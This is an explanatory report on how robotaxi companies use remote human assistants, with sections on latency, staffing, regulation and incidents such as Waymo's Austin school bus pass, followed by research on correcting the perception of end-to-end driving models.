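Waymo's cars send a request when they meet something ambiguous, even if they could proceed confidently without help. Software assigns the request to an available assistant certified for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

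Some of the questions Waymo's cars send to remote assistants are about the scene itself, such as whether a school bus is showing its signals. The answer can correct one fact without requiring the assistant to draw anything. This is quick, but the assistant's influence depends on the car sending the right question. If the car has overlooked a child beside the bus, a correct answer about the bus won't correct that error.

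All seven companies say their cars can refuse unsafe advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard is useful when the car has detected the danger.

Comparing a remote assistant's answer with the car's own reading is a much weaker safeguard when the answer concerns something the car can't interpret. A car that requests help with a bus's signals may have no confident reading to compare with the answer. In the Austin case, the car followed the assistant's wrong answer and passed the bus.

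Letting a car refuse advice also makes it harder for a remote assistant to correct the car when it detects a phantom object. If the car rejects every path through a detected object, it will also reject correct advice to drive through a phantom. For the advice to work, a person's answer must sometimes override the car's detection, and in those cases a wrong answer can cause a crash. The companies don't explain in their letters how their software weighs a person's answer against the car's detection.

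Zoox gives its assistants, called TeleGuidance tacticians, a view of what the car sees and hears and what it plans to do. Of the systems described in the letters, this is the closest to the Munich display. The tactician can assess the scene or suggest a path, and the car decides how to use the input. Zoox monitors how busy its tacticians are and may make fewer robotaxis available if too many need help. This is a sensible response to the problem in the ROADS study, where simultaneous requests left some cars waiting.

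At May Mobility, assistants suggest driving choices or approve ones the car proposes, including choices outside its pre-approved behaviour. The car may then reject, change or delay the manoeuvre. Motional's cars also propose a plan, which an assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022. That share is now about 6%, after improvements in lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These shares don't show how often Motional's cars need help overall, but the drop suggests that better driving software can remove much of the need for a tool that clears obstacles by hand.

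Aurora's driverless trucks may request help with something like an unusual road closure. Remote assistants can offer information or advice but can't drive the trucks. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Tesla allows the most direct intervention. Its assistants can change a car's path, restart its systems or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may drive it remotely. Tesla says in its letter that they can take control only at 2 miles an hour or less, and that software then limits the speed to 10 miles an hour. This could move a car whose perception has failed out of danger before anyone arrives, but, like a takeover, it doesn't correct the misreading.

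Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car from the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee in the US can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### The people who answer

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty, so people could spend little time watching any one car. Whether 70 people were enough depends on how often the cars need answers, and the companies haven't disclosed their request rates.

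About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in US road rules. A US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, calls it an unprecedented safety risk to let people without US licences influence cars on American roads.

A US licence would be some evidence that an assistant knows the local rules. But Waymo says it also tests assistants on each type of request before they handle live cases, and those tests are closer to the actual job. Error rates for its American and Philippine centres would help settle the argument, but Waymo's letter doesn't include them.

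Shift lengths vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's work under 8 hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. The ROADS sessions averaged 80 minutes, too short to test how well an assistant performs near the end of any of these shifts.

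Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time. Measuring time could encourage them to answer before they have looked properly, but Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. May Mobility turns poorly handled cases into training simulations, so assistants can practise on the kinds of scene they previously misjudged.

### Connection delay and answer time

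Connection delay is how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Answer time is much longer because it also includes the time the assistant needs to examine the scene and respond. The table combines figures from Waymo's letter with those Markey's staff obtained from other companies.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
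| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not stated |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. Averages and medians are also poor measures of a connection that is usually fast but sometimes freezes. An assistant judging whether a person is about to move may need several seconds of smooth video, even if a single message could reach the car quickly.

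Waymo says only that its average answer time is "a matter of seconds". If an answer takes 5 seconds, sending the request to the Philippines instead of a US centre adds about 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or 4%. That difference is trivial if the car is stationary and the assistant is identifying an empty bag in the road.

Delay matters much more in remote driving. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.25 seconds in each direction, a car travels about 7 metres between capturing an image and receiving a command that responds to it, not counting the driver's reaction time. The driver may also steer too far because the video doesn't yet show the effect of the previous turn. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

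Remote operators can work with a longer delay when they control the car less directly. Feiler and Diermeyer describe a study in which the video reached operators 600 milliseconds late. Operators who set trajectories steered the car more steadily than those who controlled it directly, because the car handled the small corrections. Telling the car what an object is requires even less communication, since the car can keep driving without a continuous stream of commands.

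Waymo says its remote assistants are not there to prevent imminent collisions, and an answer time of several seconds would make them unsuitable for that anyway. This weakens the argument by Markey's staff that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. A car that needs a person's answer to avoid hitting someone has an unsafe design, even if the connection takes 150 milliseconds rather than 250.

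A remote assistant's correct answer can still become wrong before the car uses it. Suppose an assistant is asked whether a school bus's signals are active and answers "no" because the lights are off. If the bus driver switches them on while the assistant is typing, the answer will be wrong by the time the car uses it. A faster connection would barely reduce this risk, because most of the delay is the time the assistant takes to respond.

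How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the question. A cardboard box will probably still be a cardboard box in a minute, but a gap in traffic may disappear in a second. A car could accept an older answer about what an object is, but check again before acting on one about signals or a clear lane. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, but an answer can also become wrong before it expires.

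Zoox says its cars would not act on out-of-date guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. However, a car can check the guidance only against its own reading of the scene. It can refuse to move if it detects a cyclist who has just entered the suggested path, but it may miss the conflict if it hasn't detected the cyclist or can't determine whether a bus's lights are flashing.

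This also complicates the Munich experts' preference for remote driving in fast-changing traffic. A remote driver can adapt as a gap closes, unlike someone who sends a single piece of advice. But delay in remote driving is most dangerous in such traffic. Brecht and colleagues recommend shared control, which makes sense here provided the car's collision avoidance isn't reacting to an object that isn't there.

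When the connection fails, the companies generally rely on the car to find a safe place to stop. Markey's staff point out that this assumes the car can do so without help. A car that stops in a live traffic lane because of a phantom object may be stuck there until someone corrects the error or drives the car manually. Several companies use extra network links, a second operations centre, or both, which can make connection failures less common.

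### Rules and audits

Under SAE International's definitions, Tesla's last-resort tool counts as remote driving, even at 10 miles an hour, because the assistant controls the car directly instead of advising it. Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour tool is harder to classify, because an employee prompts the car to move at a fixed steering angle, but the company maintains that its staff don't drive.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE International, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023. Aurora says it led the work. Under this practice, the automated system remains responsible for the manoeuvre and decides how to carry out an assistant's suggestion safely. The document also covers training and how assistants should respond to a request.

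Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against this best practice in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, examined training and daily operations, and assessed whether the work met the definition of remote assistance. Waymo says the audit confirmed that it follows the best practice, and believes it was the first company to have such an audit.

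An outside audit is better evidence than a company's description of its own training. But Waymo's account describes procedures and includes no measured rate of wrong answers. A company could follow every procedure and still have assistants who misjudge a particular type of scene. To detect this, auditors would need to test assistants on recorded cases with known answers and publish how many the assistants got wrong.

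In the US, Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance, including none for acceptable delay. They called on policymakers to set safety benchmarks before companies expand further. California has some requirements. Zoox says its training meets the state's regulations on testing automated vehicles, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. These requirements can establish who is qualified to answer without showing how often the answers are right.

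A 2022 EU regulation defines the assistant's role more closely. According to Schrank (2026), it requires assistants to be available at all times to support a Level 4 vehicle that is approaching the limits of its design. They can confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle suggests, change its route, start a minimal-risk manoeuvre or help passengers, but the vehicle remains responsible for the driving. Schrank's list doesn't include editing what the vehicle perceives, so a company that wanted to do this might need to check whether the regulation permits it.

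Germany introduced remote assistance into its road traffic law in 2021, according to *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, a report from BASt, the country's federal highway research institute. The law assigns the task to a Technical Supervisor and requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must stop safely instead. The American companies describe much the same check as a feature of their own designs.

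Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on the organisation behind the assistants. It provides for licensed operators of cars that travel with no user in charge, and makes those operators generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Detecting problems is a broader duty than responding to the car's requests for help. How far it extends to failures the car doesn't report will depend on the detailed regulations, including what monitoring they require.

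## How reliable have remote answers been in service?

No robotaxi company has published how often its remote assistants answer correctly. The public evidence is a few incidents that outsiders recorded or regulators investigated, and the companies' general statements about safety. Only one official account, of the Austin school bus case, gives both the question a car sent and the wrong answer it received.

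### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was already light, and the weather was clear and dry. The street has no central divider, and oncoming traffic also had to stop.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB. Three other vehicles passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

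The software had stopped the car correctly before anyone helped it. The car might have driven on even without that help, because other Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and as of early December 2026 the agency hasn't announced a probable cause. Investigators haven't published what the assistant saw or how long the assistant took to answer. The lights may have been small on the screen, washed out by the sun or hidden behind a passing vehicle.

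The wording of the question may have contributed to the error because it combines two questions. An assistant who thought the vehicle wasn't a school bus would give the same "No" as one who thought its lights were off. The assistant may also have seen other drivers pass and concluded that the signals were inactive, which is speculation but would be a natural mistake. Asking separately about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would at least show which judgement was wrong.

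Markey's staff asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan, and those concerns apply mainly to Waymo's centres in the Philippines. Their harder question was why the car followed the advice when every company had assured them that its cars would ignore dangerous guidance.

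### What a "No" is worth

Suppose a car is 90% sure that a school bus's signals are active, and its remote assistants give the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever answer is right. (These numbers are invented.) The car asks whether the signals are active, and an assistant answers "No".

Out of 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900 cases, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and assistants correctly answer "No" in 95. That makes 140 "No" answers, of which 45 are wrong:

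P(active, given "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

So a "No" from someone who is right 95% of the time lowers the chance that the signals are active from 90% to 32%, which is still too high for the car to drive.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Car's own estimate that the signals are active | After a "No" | After a "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 50% |
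| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 90% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 84% | More than 99.9% |

If a car treats the answer as an order, it drives off after a "No" in every row, and in the 90% case it would pass 45 active buses for every 1,000 questions. It could instead treat the answer as evidence, combine it with its own estimate, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The same decision rule applies here as for removing a hazard on a passenger's word. If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily (another invented ratio), the car should wait whenever it puts the chance that the signals are active above about 1%. A single "No" from an assistant brings the chance below that limit only if the car's estimate was about 16% or less before the answer. If the estimate was 90%, the car should keep waiting after the "No". One answer would be enough to justify driving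 in that case only if assistants were wrong no more than about once in 900 questions.

Waiting would unnecessarily delay 95 of the 140 cars that received a "No", because the bus ahead of them has its lights off. The car could ask a second assistant. Two independent "No" answers would cut the chance that the lights are on to 2.4%, and three would cut it to about 0.1%. The bus would often have left by then, so it may be simpler to wait and look again.

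Second opinions help less when the same problem affects all the assistants. If glare hides the lights in the video, all three people may miss them, and the car's own software may be struggling with the same images. The 5% figure could also mislead, because people probably overlook a small flashing light more often than they imagine one that isn't there. If assistants missed active signals 20% of the time but reported inactive signals as active only 5% of the time, a "No" would leave a 65% chance that the signals were active.

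Nobody outside Waymo knows how likely the Austin car estimated it was that the bus's signals were active. Its stopping doesn't settle this, because a car programmed to be cautious would stop for a bus even if it estimated only a 5% chance. In that case, driving on after a "No" could have been a reasonable decision based on a bad estimate, and the fault would lie partly with the software that read the lights. If the estimate was 90%, the car gave the assistant's answer far too much weight. The two explanations call for different repairs, so investigators need the car's own record as well as the assistant's.

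### The other school bus violations

Remote staff were not necessarily involved in the other violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed a series of them to its own software. Its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would set off to clear the way.

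This was a wrong prediction, and Waymo's description of it doesn't mention remote assistants. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December.

NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. The agency doesn't mention a remote answer in this case either.

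Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported on 6 January that the Austin school district said it knew of 20 illegal passes in that school year. The report came after the fix but before the case with the recorded "No". Another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route, followed on 14 January.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

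A software update that stops a car from setting off by itself doesn't stop a remote assistant from telling it the bus is inactive. At least one of the incidents after the update involved a wrong answer from an assistant, and such answers may explain only that one or a good share of them. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That's encouraging, though schools close for much of the summer, and police can only issue a citation if somebody reports the violation.

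The school bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that film passing vehicles, as many school buses do. For other kinds of questions, there is rarely an independent record to check the answer against. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open or that an object is an empty bag, and the car hits nothing, probably nobody outside the company will ever find out. The single documented error is therefore almost no guide to how common such errors are.

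### Answers that came too late in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and said it would adapt them to its current scale.

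An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 60 assistants each take 20 seconds per request, so together they can handle 180 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 250, the queue grows by 70 a minute. After 15 minutes it contains 1,050 requests, and a car that joins it will wait nearly six minutes.

A company can staff for unrelated problems because they are spread out over the day, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same minute. The cars that stop to wait then become obstacles for the rest. Assistants may also answer less accurately when they have a queue, although Waymo reported only delays and didn't publish the number of requests or the longest wait.

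Most of the confirmations probably added little. If a car's software already puts the probability that a traffic light is dark at 99%, a person's agreement adds almost nothing. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One fact sent to the whole fleet can replace thousands of individual answers, but people will catch fewer cases in which a car has mistaken a working red light for a dark one.

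The jams also raised the question of what a car should do while it waits for a remote answer, which Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, discusses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He considers a car properly classified as Level 4 if, after asking for help, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard, and he thinks the stops in junctions and live traffic lanes show why. Without one, a company could count a car blocking a junction as having reached a safe state, and so treat a late answer as harmless.

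### The Cruise car that moved without asking

On the night of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore tried to pull the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track her.

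A person looking at that picture could probably have told the car to stay still, but the second movement began and ended within seconds, before remote staff could understand what had happened. No assistant gave a wrong answer, because the design let the car act on its own reading of the collision before anyone had checked it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. This was a better remedy than a faster connection would have been. A car that has hit something it can't identify should normally wait for a person, because moving could kill someone and waiting usually just blocks a lane. The choice is harder on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the stopped car.

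Waymo's letter to Markey describes a design that raises the same issue. A collision alert should reach its operators in about a tenth of a second, but the car is meant to pull over "with or without this confirmation". A person would need longer than that to look under the car. The letter doesn't explain how the car makes sure that nobody is trapped before it moves. The car may well have such a check, and it would be surprising if Waymo had not thought about it after the Cruise crash.

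### Police signals and closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed two more recalls on the same day in November 2026. Each apparently covers its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

One recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, after which something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. The other recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

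Neither press account mentions remote assistants, so it isn't publicly known whether any of these cars asked for help or received a wrong answer. An assistant might not have helped much in the police case, since an officer hidden from the car's cameras would be hidden from the assistant too. The most useful advice would have been to wait until the officer reappeared.

More is known about the freeway incidents, because Waymo had recalled 3,871 cars for a similar problem a few months earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributed the May incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding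 other hazards, or both.

Waymo's remedy improved its cars' recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. It also provided "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that had already entered one. Waymo began returning its cars to the freeways on 25 June. The 11 incidents in October and November show that these changes together didn't solve the problem. Freeway mileage before and after isn't public, so we can't tell from these incidents whether the changes reduced the rate.

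Remote help was unlikely to keep a car out of a closure it hadn't recognised, because the car probably wouldn't have requested help. Even if it had, a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 145 metres during a five-second wait for an answer. A remote assistant can help once the car has slowed or stopped among the cones, but nobody has reported how well that worked.

Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and keep cars away from them. Like the information about power cuts, this can correct a whole fleet in advance, but it can't cover unplanned closures. In one of the November incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers.

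California's Department of Motor Vehicles eventually responded to the problem by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. As of late November, the company was still working on a permanent fix.

### What Waymo's safety record can show

Waymo can reasonably respond to these incidents by comparing its cars with human drivers. It said in its letter that in 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By September 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. In Austin, the five other vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. When Waymo's safety board decided on the school bus recall, it also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, although the recall report doesn't give the rate.

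The crash record covers the whole operation, including the remote assistants, and it could not be this good if their mistakes often led to serious injuries. But it is a very rough measure of how accurate their answers are, because most wrong answers do no damage. None of the known illegal passes of school buses ended in a collision, though several could have killed a child.

As a hypothetical example, suppose assistants give 20,000 answers a week and get 1% of them wrong, which is 10,400 wrong answers a year. If one in 10,000 of those leads to a serious crash, the assistants cause about one serious crash a year in a fleet that drives more than 200 million miles annually. With a 5% error rate, they would cause about five. Normal year-to-year variation in crashes could hide either figure, although a 5% error rate would be alarming for questions about school buses.

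Waymo's claim that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests unaided describes how often they need an answer, not how often the answer is right. Requests still open when a person replies are probably harder, and the car is more likely to act on those replies. As the software improves and the cars send fewer requests about easy scenes, the number of wrong answers could fall while the share of answers that are wrong rises.

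The claim is also an average, so it can hide periods when many more cars than usual are waiting. During the San Francisco power cut, enough cars were waiting at the same time to block streets.

### The figures nobody has published

Markey's staff found that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility replied that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead people.

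That second argument has some force. A cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that rarely does, and a public ranking could push companies to make their cars request less help. But companies have disclosed such numbers before. In November 2023, after its crash, Cruise said that its cars requested remote help about once every four to five miles and received it for 2 to 4% of their driving time. These figures are old and come from a company that has since left the robotaxi business, so they are a poor guide to Waymo's rate today.

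Markey also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional answered that it had none. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in more than 1.7 million autonomous miles, which doesn't rule out incidents where it wasn't at fault. Aurora repeated that its assistants only give advice. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which would not normally include a bad answer that didn't lead to a crash. May Mobility and Waymo, which replied five weeks after the Austin case, treated the information as confidential. Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

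An outsider who wanted to estimate an error rate would need at least the following figures, separately for each type of question.

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | Shows how much the cars rely on people |
| Share that a person answers before the car resolves them | Gives the number of answers that could affect the driving |
| Wrong answers of each sort, such as "No" for an active bus and "Yes" for an inactive one | The two mistakes have very different consequences |
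| Share of wrong answers that the car followed | Tests the claim that cars reject bad advice |
| The car's own estimate when it asked | Shows whether it gave the answer too much weight |
| The slowest answer times, including during surges | Averages hide days like the San Francisco power cut |

Waymo must already have much of this data. It logs all interactions between assistants and cars, samples them for quality checks, and scores its assistants on correctness. It could publish error rates without revealing how its software works, or give them to a regulator that publishes totals for the industry.

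To measure errors properly, someone has to work out the right answer afterwards from the full recording, preferably without knowing what the assistant said. Companies could also slip test scenes into the normal queue, as airports slip images of weapons into baggage scans. That would test assistants under ordinary working conditions, including at the end of a shift.

Checking about 1,800 randomly chosen answers would be enough to measure an error rate of around 5% to within a percentage point. Showing that errors are very rare takes a larger sample. A company that checked 3,000 answers about school buses and found no mistakes could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. At roughly that error rate, a car that was 90% sure it saw flashing lights could reasonably drive on after a single "No".

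## Can a correction reach an end-to-end model, and does it last?

A remote assistant's correct answer helps only if it changes something the car's planner uses. Perception modification works because the planner uses the edited object list and occupancy grid. In many end-to-end models, the object list is only a side output, so deleting a phantom object from it removes the box from the screen, but the car may stay stopped.

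The phantom also exists in the features, as a pattern spread over many numbers, and nobody can pick it out and erase it by hand. Researchers are instead trying to make the path depend on named concepts, to shift the features in a chosen direction, and to train models to accept corrections in words. They have tested such corrections mostly in simulators and on recorded drives.

### Changing a named concept

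CW-Net, which makes a planner choose its path only from named concepts, is one example of a concept bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes such a network in two parts. Detectors g₁ to gₘ each estimate the probability that one concept is present in the input x, and a front-end model h turns those probabilities into the output. To correct concept k, a person replaces its estimate with a value c:

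- before: output = h(g₁(x), …, gₖ(x), …, gₘ(x))
- after: output = h(g₁(x), …, c, …, gₘ(x))

As an invented example, suppose a planner sets its speed in metres per second to 12 − 10 × (stopped vehicle ahead) − 5 × (close to cyclist). If the model gives a phantom vehicle a probability of 0.9, the speed drops from 12 to 3. If a person then sets "stopped vehicle ahead" to 0, the speed returns to 12, because the phantom affects the speed only through that concept.

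Training has to make the concepts accurate as well as useful. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), developers minimise the output error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the weight of the concept error. The paper also describes the risk that a concept's probability carries extra information. For example, a network might learn to use 0.90 for a stopped car and 0.95 for a stopped truck. Someone who changes the value to 0 or 1 then erases that information too, and the path may change in a way they didn't intend.

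Concepts can also depend on each other. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a toy racing task with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right". Exactly one applies at any moment, so a person who switches off "left" must also switch on one of the others. Otherwise, the planner receives a combination that never occurred in training.

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) used an early version to predict steering angle and following distance from recorded drives, with errors competitive with those of ordinary networks. Researchers have tested CW-Net in live driving, on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. In one test, Tomov writes, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the experimental planner was responding to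 a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

Setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero might have got that car moving, but Kenny and colleagues didn't let anyone edit the concepts they displayed. Their planner also started from a list of detected objects, so the tests don't show how well a bottleneck would work in a model that plans a path directly from sensor data.

Editing concepts would have some of the same dangers as perception modification. Switching off "approaching stopped vehicle" would also remove a real vehicle behind the phantom. The set of concepts is also fixed in advance, so a person can't report a fallen tree if the model has no concept for it. Adding a concept requires labelled examples, and MIT News reports that CW-Net's training used 130 million scenes.

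### Shifting the features

A control vector changes a model's features without a bottleneck. It is a list of numbers that researchers add to the features while the model runs:

H′ = H + τV

Here H is the original set of features, V is the control vector and τ sets how strongly to apply it. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) tested the method on three networks that use past movement, the map and the traffic lights to forecast where road users will go. To make a vector for speed, they collected features from slow and fast road users, subtracted one set from the other and found the main direction of the differences. They then refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder.

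With one of these networks and recorded Waymo data, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ, with a correlation of 0.993. Setting τ to −50 lowered the speed by roughly 50%. Taş and Wagner then altered the recordings so that road users moved at about half their real speed. The network's average position error on this data was 3.27 metres, and the control vector reduced it to 1.17 metres without retraining.

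That is a large improvement, but the researchers had slowed all the road users down themselves and knew which correction to apply. A person correcting a real misreading would need to change how the model reads one road user and guess how strong the correction should be.

Control vectors can also change more than one thing. The vector for speed and the vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle were only 8 to 11 degrees apart. This makes sense because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians, but correcting a road user's class would then also change its forecast speed. The method was also less predictable on a second dataset, where the correlation for a simpler version of the speed vector fell from 0.988 to 0.877.

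In 2026, researchers applied similar edits to models that plan the car's own path. Using recorded drives, Gagvani and colleagues raised and lowered individual components of their planner's features, and the planned braking, curvature and sideways position changed predictably.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) added an autoencoder to a planner and switched off three of the autoencoder's components that seemed to harm the planner's decisions. On a benchmark of recorded drives, the edited model scored 0.593 overall, compared with 0.524 for the original model. Compared with a version that had all the autoencoder's components switched on, it scored higher for staying on drivable road (0.875, up from 0.746) and avoiding collisions (0.972, up from 0.918), but lower for making progress (0.538, down from 0.638). Because the edit applied to every scene, it made the model more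 cautious in general and didn't correct a particular misreading.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that a component for "car ahead" influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often stop at them. An engineer who suppressed that component to remove a phantom car might therefore also change how the model responds to a red light.

### Correcting the car in words

A driver would find it easier to say "that's only a reflection" than to adjust a feature. Vision-language-action models already accept text. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes two, LMDrive and SimLingo, that use language while driving in closed loop, where each action affects what the model encounters next. According to the paper, misinterpreting the words can immediately affect the driving.

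*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave passengers' instructions to the model OpenEMMA in recorded scenes. The instructions changed the planned paths, but their effect depended on how clearly people phrased them.

A changed path doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) retrained four open models on recorded drives with instructions from a navigation app. The models' path errors fell by 23 to 59% on drives with a passenger giving directions, but the instructions themselves still had inconsistent effects. The models could have improved simply by learning how people usually drive.

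*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows an instruction or would have driven that way anyway. It runs each scene twice with opposite instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", both of which are safe. A model that always turns left succeeds in half the runs but never succeeds with both instructions in the same scene. For 93.2% of the successful runs in simulation, the run with the opposite instruction failed. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score but did not succeed with both instructions in any scene.

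These tests used closed-loop simulation, which is stronger evidence than comparing paths on recorded data. But they mostly concerned what the car should do, and correcting a misreading means telling it what is there. Manalu and colleagues came closer to this by editing written reasons, but the edits changed the path only modestly. If a model can't reliably go left or straight ahead when asked, developers shouldn't depend on a sentence to make it detect a cyclist.

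### What a takeover can teach

Even a successful correction on the road usually applies only to that car at that moment. Another car with the same software can make the same mistake. To make the correction last, engineers have to record the event, work out what went wrong, label the data, retrain the model, test it and release an update.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When someone takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it, including the sensor data, the model's outputs and the person's driving. The researchers discarded incomplete recordings, which left 11,162 takeovers.

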